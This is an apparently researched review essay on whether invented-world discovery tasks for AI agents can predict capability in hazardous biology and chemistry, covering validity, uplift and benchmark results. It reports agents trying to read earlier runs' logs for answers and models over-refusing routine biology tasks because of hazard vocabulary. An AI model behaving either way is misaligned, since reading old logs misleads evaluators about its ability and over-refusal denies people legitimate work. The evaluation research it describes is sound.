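# Do invented-world reasoning tasks predict AI ability in real hazardous science?

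## What are invented-world science tasks, and what is asked of them?

In AI testing, an invented world is a simulated system with made-up laws that a test-taker must discover by experiment. The test-taker is usually an agent, which is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that acts in steps, using tools and reading their results. The agent picks an experiment, the simulator returns measurements, and after some rounds the agent submits an account of how the system works. The test's author can mark the answer because they know the hidden law, which is the rule or program that generated the data.

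*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of two populations in a small artificial ecosystem. The agent can measure both, change the rate at which nutrients arrive, and add to one population or hold it fixed, but it can perform only a limited number of runs. The populations affect each other only through two unmeasured resources, though a natural first guess is that they compete directly. Each population feeds on one resource and depletes the one that the other needs. Such a resource is a latent state, a quantity that affects a system's behaviour but that ordinary instruments can't measure directly. A computer program invented this arrangement, so no ecology textbook describes it.

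Most people who build these tasks want to measure scientific reasoning in general. Safety evaluators want to know, more narrowly, whether an AI system could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Invented worlds look attractive for this because they require scientific reasoning but contain nothing dangerous. It is much less clear whether scores on these tasks predict anything about real hazardous science.

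### Why a right answer may show only memory

On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, specialists with doctorates score between 65% and 74%, and leading language models now score above 90%. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, take the models' scores as a sign of what they have learned about known science, which leaves open what they could discover. The difficulty is contamination, which occurs when a test's answers, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, writes that a contaminated test measures recognition instead of what it was supposed to measure.

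Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, measured how often models could produce a formula from memory. They told each model which quantity to predict and which inputs to use, with names, units and typical ranges, then asked for the formula without showing it any data. They counted a formula as recalled when at least three of five attempts had the same structure as the reference. GPT-6 recalled 76.0% of the formulas in AI-Feynman, a collection of textbook equations, and 33.9% of 118 formulas from research papers. A formula can sometimes be worked out from the units alone, so some of these matches may not be recall, but the model still produced them without data. A high score for "discovering" the textbook equations from data would therefore prove very little.

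One remedy is the counterfactual variant, a real scientific law altered on purpose so that remembering the original gives the wrong answer. Under Newton's law of gravity, for example, the force between two masses falls with the square of the distance. Huang and colleagues cite an altered version in which it falls with the distance to the power of 1.5. When the distance doubles, real gravity drops to a quarter, while the altered force drops to about 35%. An agent can detect the difference by measuring the force at two distances.

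The idea goes back at least to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which found that language models of the time did substantially worse on altered versions of familiar tasks, even where a separate check showed that they had mostly understood the alteration. In *SciGame* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues made the comparison tighter by building pairs of worlds that have the same inputs and possible experiments and differ only in their law. They also confirmed that one world's true equations fail the test in the other. Given a fixed batch of observations and no candidate formulas, nine models found the exact form of classic historical laws in 58.6% of attempts on average, but never found the exact form of the altered versions. Familiarity probably explains much of that gap, though perhaps not all, because some alterations add terms and interactions, which makes the law harder for anybody to find.

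A fully invented world departs further from known science than a counterfactual variant, which keeps the outline of something known. Ji and colleagues generate each system from a private seed, a secret number that fixes the random choices. In twelve of their twenty subject areas, they also discard any system whose equations match one of 300 named laws. Matches are rare, at about one candidate in 20,000 in two of the areas.

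An agent in an invented world can still use the scientific methods it learned in training, such as isolating a variable or testing a hypothesis. *Alien Biology* (Oblinger) treats it as an open question how much that knowledge helps in a universe where facts about Earth give no advantage. It seems right to let agents keep these methods, since human scientists also bring methods to new problems.

### A test with nothing dangerous in it

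The second attraction is safe subject matter. Asking people or models to carry out steps towards a weapon, to test whether they can, is unacceptable, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers have to rely on safe proxy tasks. Many existing proxies are question sets. The best known, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses 1,273 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in such tests are no longer informative, although a harder group still distinguishes between models.

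Hazardous vocabulary can also make models refuse routine tasks, because AI developers train and filter their models to refuse dangerous requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that agents refused between 7% and 74% of routine biology tasks adapted from published work, depending on the model and its set-up. Most agents refused these tasks more often than tasks with a concealed risk, apparently because the routine ones contained many words like "pathogen". GPT-5.5's refusal rate was 40% at the API layer, the gateway through which requests reach the model, and only 4% once the agent had reasoned about the task. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Stephen Turner writes that nearly every model he tried refused to help check the facts in his own review article, so he checked them by hand.

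If an evaluator marks refusals as failures, the score partly measures the safety filter. A task about an ecosystem of two unnamed populations contains little that would trigger a filter, and its designer can publish the whole test without teaching anyone anything harmful. But nothing in the task connects it to weapons, so someone has to argue for that connection.

### Three kinds of validity

Testing specialists discuss such arguments in terms of validity, the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. Three kinds of validity matter for invented-world tasks.

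Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Writing a mathematics exam in difficult English weakens its construct validity, because some pupils will lose marks for poor reading.

External validity is the extent to which a result found under test conditions holds in the setting one cares about. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a system that excels at International Mathematical Olympiad problems also solves textbook linear algebra questions, which come in other formats.

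Predictive validity is the extent to which a test score forecasts a later or separate outcome. A university entrance exam has predictive validity if applicants with higher marks go on to get better degrees.

Salaudeen and colleagues add that the wider the gap between what a test measured and what someone claims from it, the stronger the evidence has to be. The gap between olympiad problems and linear algebra is small, but the gap between olympiad problems and "human-expert-level mathematical reasoning" is large. The gap between a simulated ecosystem and a weapons laboratory is surely larger. Articles on language model tests often lack such evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests and found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. It also found that 40.7% used artificial tasks for at least part of the test, and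 fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

### From a score to a harm

The psychometrician Michael Kane proposed a way of handling long steps. In Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, the recommendation is to spell out the interpretation of a score in detail and let those details determine what evidence to collect. For an evaluator who wants to read danger off an invented world, the interpretation is a chain:

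score in the invented world → general skill at inquiry → skill on real data → useful ability in hazardous work → real-world harm

Each arrow is a claim about the world, and each could be false.

A high score does not show general skill at inquiry if agents do well for some other reason. Ji and colleagues have agents write their hypotheses in a small modelling language with a fixed vocabulary of mathematical responses. A developer could train a model on thousands of worlds from the same generator, and the model might become good at guessing what that generator tends to produce. It could have this advantage even if a private seed hid the particular world used in the test. Inquiry also may not be a single skill. Wiemann and colleagues found that the model with the most accurate predictions was not the one that best explained the physics. Oblinger expects an agent that does well in an invented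 biology to do comparably well in an invented chemistry or physics, but calls this an untested hypothesis.

General skill may fail to carry over to real data. In a simulator, the noise follows a rule the designer chose, and a correct answer is guaranteed to exist. Real measurements are affected by mislabelled samples, drifting instruments and causes nobody recorded. Researchers also get most of their hypotheses from their field's literature. If success on real problems depends mainly on knowing that literature, a test designed to make that knowledge useless will predict little of that success.

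Skill on real data may in turn add nothing useful to hazardous work, because analysis may not be what holds people back. They also need materials, equipment and practised hands. Usefulness is comparative, too, and the usual word for it is uplift: the improvement in what a person achieves with AI help, compared with the same work without it. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio,

U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI),

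where the people working without AI may still use search engines and other ordinary resources. A value of 1 means that the AI added nothing, and a value of 5 means a fivefold improvement. The ratio depends heavily on who the person is. A team that already succeeds 80% of the time cannot get beyond 1.25, whatever the model can do, while a novice who succeeds 1% of the time reaches 5 by succeeding 5% of the time, and still fails in nineteen attempts out of twenty. Uplift is thus a property of a model and a user together, and a test that an agent takes alone cannot measure it.

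The last step is from useful ability to harm. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) point out that important parts of an attack, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection, are not biological. An attacker with real technical ability can fail at any of these. Harm also depends on intent, which access to a capable model may increase by making someone more confident of success and so more willing to try.

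Several steps can each be plausible while the conclusion they lead to is more likely wrong than right. For example, if an evaluator were 80% confident in each of the four steps, and the doubts were independent, confidence in the conclusion would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. These figures are only illustrative, and real doubts would overlap.

No one can directly check whether a proxy predicts performance on dangerous work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest validating the proxy on harmless tasks that resemble it, and extending the conclusion to less similar tasks only if the proxy predicts those results well. Their example of a sufficient standard is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on tasks it was not fitted to. That is a modest bar, since nearly three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained,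 and extending the conclusion to dangerous work would still depend on a judgment that the tasks are similar enough.

### Documented work and new research

"Hazardous work" in that chain covers two different activities. One is reproducing documented work, which requires finding the account, understanding it and getting the procedure to work. The other is new research, where the desired result has not been recorded anywhere.

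Documented work and new research tend to attract different people. Ackerman and colleagues contrast a small extremist cell, which would struggle to acquire and use any agent at all, with a state programme that is already highly skilled and might want help reaching industrial scale or creating something novel. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly distinguishes three scenarios: lowering the threshold for would-be attackers, enhancing existing capability, and developing novel agents. The first mostly involves documented work, the third is new research, and the second falls somewhere between. Industry statements can blur these distinctions. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents working with biological software may make capabilities "more accessible, scalable, or sophisticated", but a system could make old methods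 more accessible without making anything more sophisticated.

Invented worlds resemble only new research. Their designers keep the search for an unknown law but remove everything that a person repeating documented work would depend on, including literature, published methods and expert advice. Repeating documented work comes closest to this search when a copied procedure fails and someone must find out why, but even then others usually know the likely causes and have often written them down. A model could therefore fail every invented-world task and still be a capable guide to existing methods. This affects how far the tests can be relied on, because Ackerman and colleagues judge low-skill actors to be more likely than high-capability ones to attempt a biological attack, and to have more to gain from a model's help.

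## What does an AI agent do in an invented world, and how well do current models do?

Researchers call an attempt at one invented world an episode. The ecosystem with two populations and two hidden resources is a good example because Ji and colleagues published its prices, its settings, and a tally of what one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, did there.

### One episode in the ecosystem

The agent starts with a written description of the world and 243 units to spend on experiments. The description lists what the agent can measure and change, and warns that some signals may be uninformative. It leaves out the equations, the amount of measurement noise and the number of hidden resources.

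Like most worlds in *Unsatz*, the ecosystem has what engineers call a state-space form:

dx/dt = f(x, z, u; θ),  dz/dt = g(x, z, u; θ),  y = h(x, z; θ) + ε

The two populations are x, the two hidden resources are z, and the nutrient supply, which the agent sets, is u. The function f gives the rate at which the populations change, and g does the same for the resources. The function h turns the true quantities into instrument readings y, with some random noise ε added. The coefficients θ are fixed numbers such as growth rates. The agent has to find f, g and h and work out how many quantities z contains. If it already knew the functions, it would only have to estimate θ, which is fairly routine.

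The agent can buy seven kinds of measurement, and GPT-6 Astra bought some of each.

| Purchase | What the agent gets | Price | Number bought | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Both populations over time, from the usual start | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chosen start | A run from starting populations that the agent picks | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Impulse | A run with a sudden addition to one population | 6 | 2 | 12 |
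| Clamp | A run with one population held fixed for a while | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Supply change | A run at a different nutrient supply | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Probe | A run from a wider range of starts, up to three times as long | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| Assay | The exact value of one hidden resource at one moment | 15 | 7 | 105 |

These purchases come to 242 units, leaving one unspent. Each kind of purchase gives the agent different information. For instance, if the agent holds one population fixed, that population can no longer respond to the other, so the other's next changes show the effect of the fixed one. Assays are expensive because they reveal what the ordinary instruments miss. If the agent asks for a third resource, it gets nothing and still spends 15 units, but it learns that there are only two.

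The budget for experiments is fairly generous. For each world, Ji and colleagues ran a procedure that was given the true law and searched for the lowest-budget set of experiments from which it could estimate the coefficients. They then multiplied that amount by a random factor between 2.5 and 4 to set the agent's budget. An agent therefore has room to recover from a wrong first idea, but not to explore without limit.

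To propose a law, the agent writes a short program with one equation for each quantity and leaves the coefficients blank for an automatic fitter to fill in. The fitter simulates the program under every experiment the agent has run and adjusts the coefficients to minimize the squared differences between simulation and measurement. It then returns the coefficients and the remaining mismatch, known as the training error. Fits don't count against the experiment budget. The agent cannot run its own code, so the fitter's output is the only numerical feedback it gets on a hypothesis.

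GPT-6 Astra ran 32 fits. Once its assays had established that there were two hidden resources, it compared one-resource and two-resource models as more data came in. With x₁ and x₂ as the populations and r as one of the resources, two of the four equations in its final program were

dx₁/dt = c·x₁/(q + x₁) + x₁·(r − b),  dr/dt = A·u − (h + v·x₁ + p·x₂)·r

where the remaining letters are coefficients. The first equation makes the population grow faster when the resource is plentiful. In the second, the nutrient supply replenishes the resource and both populations use it up.

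Only the last submitted program counts, and the agent never sees the tests that decide its score. For the ecosystem there are 17 hidden experiments in three groups. Eight start from populations or supplies beyond the ordinary range, with some populations several times larger than any the agent could have set up. Six involve interventions, including kinds or sizes that were not for sale. Three last ten times as long as a standard run. For each group, the scorer takes the typical gap between the predicted and true curves (the root-mean-square error) and divides it by the natural spread of the measured quantity. The final error E is the worst of the three results:

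E = max(E₁, E₂, E₃), and the agent solves the world if E < 0.1.

Even on the hardest group of tests, the prediction error must be less than a tenth of the system's own variation. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.091 and passed.

GPT-6 Astra passed with a law that was partly wrong. In its program, both populations deplete both resources, whereas in the true ecosystem each depletes only one. This is common. Of the 230 programs that passed across the whole test, only six had the same terms as the true law, and 25 had a different number of hidden quantities. A pass therefore does not show that the agent worked out the true mechanism. Ji and colleagues deliberately score predictions because different formulas can describe the same behaviour, and a good prediction is enough for many practical uses.

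### How nine models did

Ji and colleagues ran nine language models on 80 worlds, four from each of twenty subject areas. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 worlds, or 60%, and Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, solved 38. The other seven models solved between 17 and 24 each, too close together to rank. Changing the limit from 0.1 would change these totals but not the order of the top two models. They would have solved 38 and 27 worlds with a limit of 0.05, and 59 and 49 with a limit of 0.2.

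| Kind of world | Worlds | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Conventional methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that change over time | 36 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Systems that change over time and space | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Fixed relationships between quantities | 16 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Random processes | 16 | 9 | 7 | do not apply |

The last column counts the worlds solved by at least one of nine methods that don't use a language model, given any of three sets of experiments. These methods range from automated equation search to small neural networks. They match the best agents in worlds where nothing changes over time but fall far behind in the others. They cannot choose experiments, but that does not seem to explain the gap, because they solved only six of 64 worlds from the one set that GPT-6 Astra had collected itself. The language models were evidently doing more than fitting curves.

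Results vary widely between subject areas. Each area had 36 episodes, with each of the nine models attempting four worlds. Agents solved 34 of the 36 in an area where substances react and spread along a line. They solved one in another area, which imitates a reaction vessel with some unmeasured substances. Both areas sound like chemistry, so it is hard to predict a world's difficulty from its apparent subject.

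A single attempt is also an unreliable measure of what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each made two more attempts at 20 of the worlds. Where the first attempt had failed, later ones succeeded in 12 of 40 cases. To show that a model lacks an ability, an evaluator would need at least several attempts at each world.

### Why agents fail

An agent can fail because it ran the wrong experiments or because it drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. To distinguish these cases, Ji and colleagues fitted the true law, with its coefficients left blank, to the data from each of the 490 failed episodes. In 268 of them (55%), the fitted law passed the hidden tests, so the agent had enough data but lacked the right equations. In another 37%, the data were sufficient, but the fit had to start from the correct coefficients. In the remaining 9%, the data were insufficient.

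The researchers also swapped data between agents. In worlds that GPT-6 Astra had solved, its equations passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to data from a failing agent's experiments. The failing agents' equations passed in 11 of 197 cases when fitted to data from GPT-6 Astra's experiments.

Finding good equations was clearly the bottleneck here. I would not generalize this to all research, because the budgets were set to make data easy to get. Even random experiments were usually enough to recover the coefficients of a known law. In a real laboratory, getting informative data may well be harder than finding the equations.

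Hidden quantities explain some of the difficulty. Excluding one group of worlds built as networks, agents solved 71% of episodes in changing systems with no hidden quantities and 23% in those with at least one. But when four models repeated 18 of the harder worlds with every hidden quantity made visible, they solved only 17 of 72 episodes, up from eight. Agents often knew which quantities mattered but still wrote the wrong equations for them.

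Agents also tend to trust a close fit too much. In a different ecosystem, the first program from DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, a cheaper Chinese model, had an error of 0.29 on the hidden tests. Its final program cut the training error by 76%, and the error on the hidden tests rose to 126. The agent had removed a term that kept the second population, b, in check. At the lowest nutrient supply, its new equation was

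db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b²

The population shrinks below about 0.97, where the negative term is larger, and grows without limit above that threshold. None of the agent's runs at the lowest supply had reached 0.97, so its data didn't reveal the mistake. One hidden test, at a supply where the threshold was 1.8, started the population near 7.3, so the equation predicted unlimited growth. An experiment designed to break the new equation might have caught the problem, but the agent had judged the equation by the data used to derive it.

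A few failures lower a model's score without showing much about its scientific reasoning. In one world, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash left out the lines that connect the experimental settings to the program, so their predictions ignored the settings. Claude Fable 5.1 made the same mistake, but found it by trying a tiny example and fixed it. Qwen 3.8 Max reached its text-length limit in half of its episodes. However, Ji and colleagues calculate that missing submissions and omitted measurements could account for at most eight of the 52 worlds separating the top two models from the bottom two.

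### Whether one discovery helps with the next

Scientists often take a mechanism they have found in one system and try it in another. To test whether agents can do this, Ji and colleagues built four sets of three worlds. In each set, the first world and a related world share a mechanism, but it acts on different variables in each, and the other equations differ too. The third world is a control, identical to the related world except that a different mechanism replaces the shared one.

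After an agent had investigated the first world, fresh copies of it attempted the other two. Some copies received the program from the first investigation, some received the first world's true program, and some received nothing. Copies with a correct program solved the related world in 15 of 42 episodes, compared with 5 of 64 for copies without one. In the control world, which lacked the shared mechanism, the counts were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64. The advantage nearly disappeared there, so it probably came from the shared mechanism and not from seeing an example of a well-written program.

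The researchers supplied the correct program in 36 of the 42 episodes, because agents solved the first world in only six studies. When an agent's own program was correct, it led to success in the related world in five of six cases, compared with two of six for copies that started fresh. Incorrect programs led to success in one of 29 cases. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that agents can reuse a correct idea, but much weaker evidence that they build up knowledge by themselves. Both worlds also came from the same generator and used the same modelling language, so moving between them is a much smaller step than moving from a simulation to real data.

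### Other tests

*DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to simulate a whole cycle of research. Agents walk around a text-based world, pick up objects and use instruments to complete 120 tasks on eight themes. In one task, the agent must discover that a crystal's frequency equals 96 times its density reading plus 102, then use this to start a reactor. Agents are scored on whether they finish the task, take the relevant steps and can explain what they found. Agents of the time struggled with most tasks. Jansen and colleagues made their world simplified but realistic so that background knowledge would be useful, whereas later designers have mostly tried to make that knowledge useless.

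Wiemann and colleagues wrote 22 worlds of moving particles with unfamiliar forces. In one world the force reverses direction at regular intervals, and in another ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The agent has up to 16 rounds in which to release test particles and choose when to measure them. It then submits a program that predicts their motion and a short written explanation. To pass, the program's squared error must be below 10% of the natural variance, and the explanation must score at least nine out of ten. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation using a rubric written by experts. Because the limit applies to squared errors, a typical error can be as large as 32% of the natural standard deviation. The prediction half of this test is therefore more lenient than *Unsatz*, which has no equivalent of the explanation half.

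Wiemann and colleagues report that the strongest agents pass about half of the worlds, but that figure is for Claude Opus 4.7 when it has five attempts at each world and needs only one success. With a single attempt, it passes 26%. GPT-5.5 passes 22% with one attempt and 36% with five. Both models are older than the leaders in *Unsatz*, so newer ones would probably do better.

Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the world with the reversing force twice, with only the random seed changed, and the results show how much can depend on how long the agent chooses to measure. In the first attempt, it noticed an oscillation, measured over longer periods and found the law in four rounds. In the second, it guessed from the early motion that the force was steady, then measured over shorter and shorter periods, where the reversal was invisible, and confidently submitted the wrong law.

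Wiemann and colleagues blame such failures mainly on too little experimentation, but their tally of 50 failed runs suggests that a lack of ideas matters at least as much. In 15 runs, the largest group, the agent never considered the right kind of law, while nine runs failed because of poorly chosen experiments. In all ten attempts at a world with three hidden kinds of particle, the agent assumed there was only one. Another ten runs failed because the agent's code broke down when particles came very close together, in some cases after the agent had found the correct force. One weakness of the tally is that Claude Opus 4.7 classified the failures, including 30 of its own. Still, the tally is consistent with Ji and colleagues' finding that agents usually lack the right equations rather than the data.

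The British research funding agency ARIA has tested an agent called Albert, described in *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026). The same language model plays all of Albert's roles. A Theorist proposes hypotheses, a Director picks one to test and a Technician carries out the experiment, in a loop that can run for 24 hours. Albert was tested in five worlds, modelled loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause-and-effect problems, with about five rules in each. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics.

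The scoring inflates the models' results in two ways. First, Albert attempts each world three times and only the best run counts. An agent that found every rule in 30% of its runs would have a 66% chance of full marks (1 − 0.7³). Second, wrong rules are not penalized. As Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge, a model that finds three rules and invents two false ones can score the same as a model that finds only the three. In real research, someone would waste time and materials acting on the false rules. However, partly correct rules earn nothing, which lowers scores.

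Percentages from different tests are not comparable. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash solved 18 of the 80 worlds in *Unsatz*, or 23%. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), another collection of simulated discovery tasks, the same model succeeded in 58% of the core tasks and 34% of the harder ones. A scripted reference solver succeeded in 98% and 92%, so nearly all of the tasks were solvable. A success rate means very little unless it is reported with the worlds used, the number of attempts and the rule for passing.

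### Leaks and favourable worlds

A score can also be wrong because the agent found the answer in old records instead of working it out. In Albert's early runs, agents could sometimes see the logs of previous attempts, and some tried to read them. Rowstron and Chadha do not regard this as cheating, since old logs are useful evidence to anyone solving a problem. But an agent that copies an earlier answer has shown only that it can search files. Shared logs also mean that repeated runs are not independent, so one lucky discovery may be counted several times. ARIA now isolates the runs and restricts what agents can remember between them.

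Unlike contamination through training data, this kind of leak gives the agent the answer during the test, so keeping the worlds secret from AI developers does not prevent it. The transfer experiment roughly indicates how much a leak could help. Agents with a correct law from a related world succeeded 36% of the time, against 8% for those without one, and the answer to the same world would presumably help far more. Ji and colleagues reduce the risk by giving agents only three tools, none of which can open files or run code. This restriction makes the test less realistic, because working scientists use code all the time.

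The other threat is that worlds a language model helped to create may favour language models. Rowstron and Chadha raise this possibility but leave the question open. It is plausible because a model inventing a strange chemistry may use the ideas it generates most readily, and a second model with similar training may try the same ideas early on. The law would then be easy to guess even though it appears in no textbook.

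Drawing the equations at random is a partial remedy. Familiar guesses did badly in *Unsatz*, where two of the 34 final programs that matched a well-known nonlinear law passed, compared with 228 of the other 658. But people still chose the vocabulary the generator draws from, and the agents receive that vocabulary in their instructions. Worlds written by people can also contain familiar ideas. Those of Wiemann and colleagues include dark matter, extra dimensions and a luminiferous ether, all of which physicists have discussed at length in print.

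Marking could introduce a similar bias if a language model gives higher marks to explanations written in the style of its own family. In the particle worlds, Claude Opus 4.6 marked Claude Opus 4.7, but it gave GPT-5.5 higher marks than Opus 4.7 when agents had eight rounds or fewer, which counts against simple favouritism. For Albert, models from two families did the marking, and their marks have agreed so far. To check the worlds for a similar bias, researchers could have several model families write them and compare how agents do in worlds written by their own family and by others.

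## Which parts of real research can an invented world contain?

Every test leaves something out, and it matters to a safety evaluator whether the missing part could be added. An omission is contingent if a better simulator could repair it, and structural if the repair would require the test's author to know something that only the real world can supply. Leaving out thermometer drift is a contingent omission, because engineers know how thermometers drift and could program it. But suppose that real cell cultures sometimes die for a reason nobody has found. Leaving out that reason is a structural omission, because an author can make simulated cultures die but has to make up the cause.

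Contingent omissions should shrink as simulators improve, while structural ones permanently limit what we can infer from a score. Four features of current worlds might be structural. Agents choose actions from a fixed list. The world's author guarantees that the agent can express the answer and has enough resources to run the experiments needed to find it. The simulator carries out every command perfectly. The world has no scientific community or history.

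In the table, "contained" means that at least one existing world includes the stage, "could be contained" means that a better simulator could add what is missing, and "cannot be contained" means that no simulator could add it.

| Stage of research | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question: noticing something odd | Contained | An agent can explore a world without an assigned question |
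| Choosing a question: judging whether the answer matters | Cannot be contained | Importance depends on people and needs outside the world |
| Reading the literature | Could be contained | An author can write background texts, including wrong ones |
| Framing a model | Contained | Agents choose the quantities and the equations |
| Designing an experiment | Contained | Agents choose the conditions, timing and order |
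| Carrying it out: recorded kinds of error | Could be contained | A simulator can copy error rates from laboratory logs |
| Carrying it out: hand skill | Cannot be contained | Nobody can program know-how that nobody can describe |
| Measuring | Could be contained | Random noise is common, but drift and mix-ups need adding |
| Judging whether a result is sound | Contained | Some worlds include useless signals or have nothing to discover |
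| Troubleshooting: known kinds of fault | Could be contained | An author can plant a fault that someone once diagnosed |
| Troubleshooting: unexplained faults | Cannot be contained | An author can't supply a cause that nobody knows |
| Deciding when to stop | Could be contained | An author can include questions that have no reachable answer |

### Choosing a question

Most invented-world tasks give the agent a question to answer, but *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does not. Its framework, LongChang, puts an agent in a simulated glass room with balls and boxes and tells it to explore freely and report what it learns. One of the 15 scenes has ordinary physics, and each of the others changes one physical law. In one, a steady force drives the red ball north, and any push or throw switches the force off for a while. The agent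 has up to 100 turns to move objects and build apparatus such as a pendulum.

A language model then judges the agent's report. To count as a discovery, the report must identify the altered law in full, including the objects and conditions it applies to, and the recorded experiments must support every claim. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in seven of its 42 runs (16.7%). The other eleven models made none.

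The scene with the northward force shows how an agent can find its own question. GPT-6 Astra was holding the blue ball when the red one started to move. It postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay and worked out that pushes pause the force. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its original plan.

The lack of a question doesn't explain most of the failures, though. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue for each scene, its discovery rate rose only to 28.6%. Its unguided reports nearly always had enough evidence for their claims (97.6%) but seldom gave the full law (19.0%). In one scene it showed that the red balls it tested attract each other, but not how the force changes with distance. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the evidence check.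 A model credited with no discoveries may therefore have noticed a good deal. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, comes from the same developer as the only successful model, so the marking is worth repeating with a judge from another company.

Scientists also ask whether an answer would matter, which depends on what other people know and need. Nobody outside the glass room needs to know why the red ball moves. *LLM-IDEA* (2026), which tests agents in an invented "Alien Universe", similarly notes that success there measures capability but adds no knowledge about nature. The world's designer could assign a value to each question, but the agent would then be learning the designer's preferences. Leaving out judgments of importance matters little for documented work, where the goal is fixed from the start, but matters more for new research.

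### Reading the literature

Alien Biology (Oblinger, 2025) is the most developed plan for giving an invented world a literature. Researchers would encode thousands of real biological processes on Earth as formal structures and train a generative model on them. From the Krebs cycle, a loop of reactions that cells use to release energy, the model might learn that metabolism often runs in cycles whose products feed back into earlier steps. It would keep that pattern, discard the actual molecules, and generate new organisms with their own cycles.

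Each world is a nested structure, in which an ecosystem contains organisms, organisms contain organs, and organs contain numbers of molecules. Biological processes are functions that change this structure. If s(t) is the complete state of the world at time t, then

s(t + 1) = next(s(t)),

where "next" runs every active process once. The agent never sees s directly. It has a set of measurements, each of which reads part of the state, and a set of actions, each of which changes part of it. It might have to predict which organisms will catch a disease, or return a sick population to health. A project page by Oblinger (2025) lists a working simulator with diseases and diagnostic tasks.

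An invented world can represent the scientific literature as an adjustable layer of names and descriptions, which Oblinger calls the skin. A minimal skin gives the agent little more than a list of symbols, while a full one describes in detail how the parts interact, much as published work does for a biologist. The names can mislead, because a generated name need not match what a part does. An experimenter could change the skin to vary how much an agent knows at the start while keeping the underlying world the same, which is impossible in a real field.

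Oblinger distinguishes learning from text (Type A), from interaction with a system (Type B) and from collaboration with teachers or colleagues (Type C). Alien Biology is meant to measure Type B. It assumes that agents have already learned general research strategies from text, and it leaves out collaboration.

Oblinger's generalization from alien biology alone relies on the untested hypothesis that Types A and B are independent. Under this hypothesis, an agent would learn strategies from reading, and a separate, general capacity would determine how far it could extend them. Oblinger therefore expects success in alien biology to carry over to other invented sciences, provided the agent's training has covered those fields adequately. The exception is abilities that may be innate in humans, such as complex spatial reasoning.

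There are reasons to doubt the hypothesis. What an agent has read influences which experiments it thinks of, so a better-read agent may learn more from the same world. The results of Ji and colleagues also fit poorly with a single general capacity. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved six of their 16 worlds with fixed relationships and one of their 16 with random processes, while DeepSeek v4.1 Flash solved none of the first kind and five of the second. These numbers are small, and uneven training might explain the difference. A more direct test would be to train a copy of a model further on biology texts and compare it with the original. If the copy improved in alien biology but not in alien chemistry, the score would partly reflect what the model had read.

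Even a full skin would not give the world a scientific community. With more effort, a builder could have language models write thousands of papers, some of them mistaken, and play colleagues who give advice. This would reproduce the form of collaboration, but the simulated colleagues would have only the information that the author or their own training had given them, whereas a real colleague may know that one incubator in the building runs warm.

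*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) measured how well a language model fills gaps of this kind, using 52 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. Each task includes a simulated copy, or twin, of the laboratory. When a language model played the laboratory from the task description alone, its answers deviated from the real record in 41% of requests. When it also had the laboratory's raw files, they deviated in 14%. A task author can therefore invent a research community, but has to take a real field's accumulated experience from that field. An invented version of hazardous science necessarily leaves this experience out, because it concerns real materials.

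### Framing a model and designing an experiment

Invented worlds capture model framing better than any other stage of research, because the agent has to work out both the quantities and the equations itself. Agents also design experiments, but usually from a fixed list, such as the seven kinds available in Ji and colleagues' ecosystem. A researcher in a real laboratory can try something that nobody listed. Builders of invented worlds have responded to this limit in two ways.

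LongChang lets agents make their own equipment. GPT-6 Astra built a flat pan to compare the weights of two balls, then rebuilt it with walls after the red ball drifted off. Being able to build equipment seems to matter, since the model's discovery rate fell from 16.7% to 4.8% when Yang and colleagues disabled construction.

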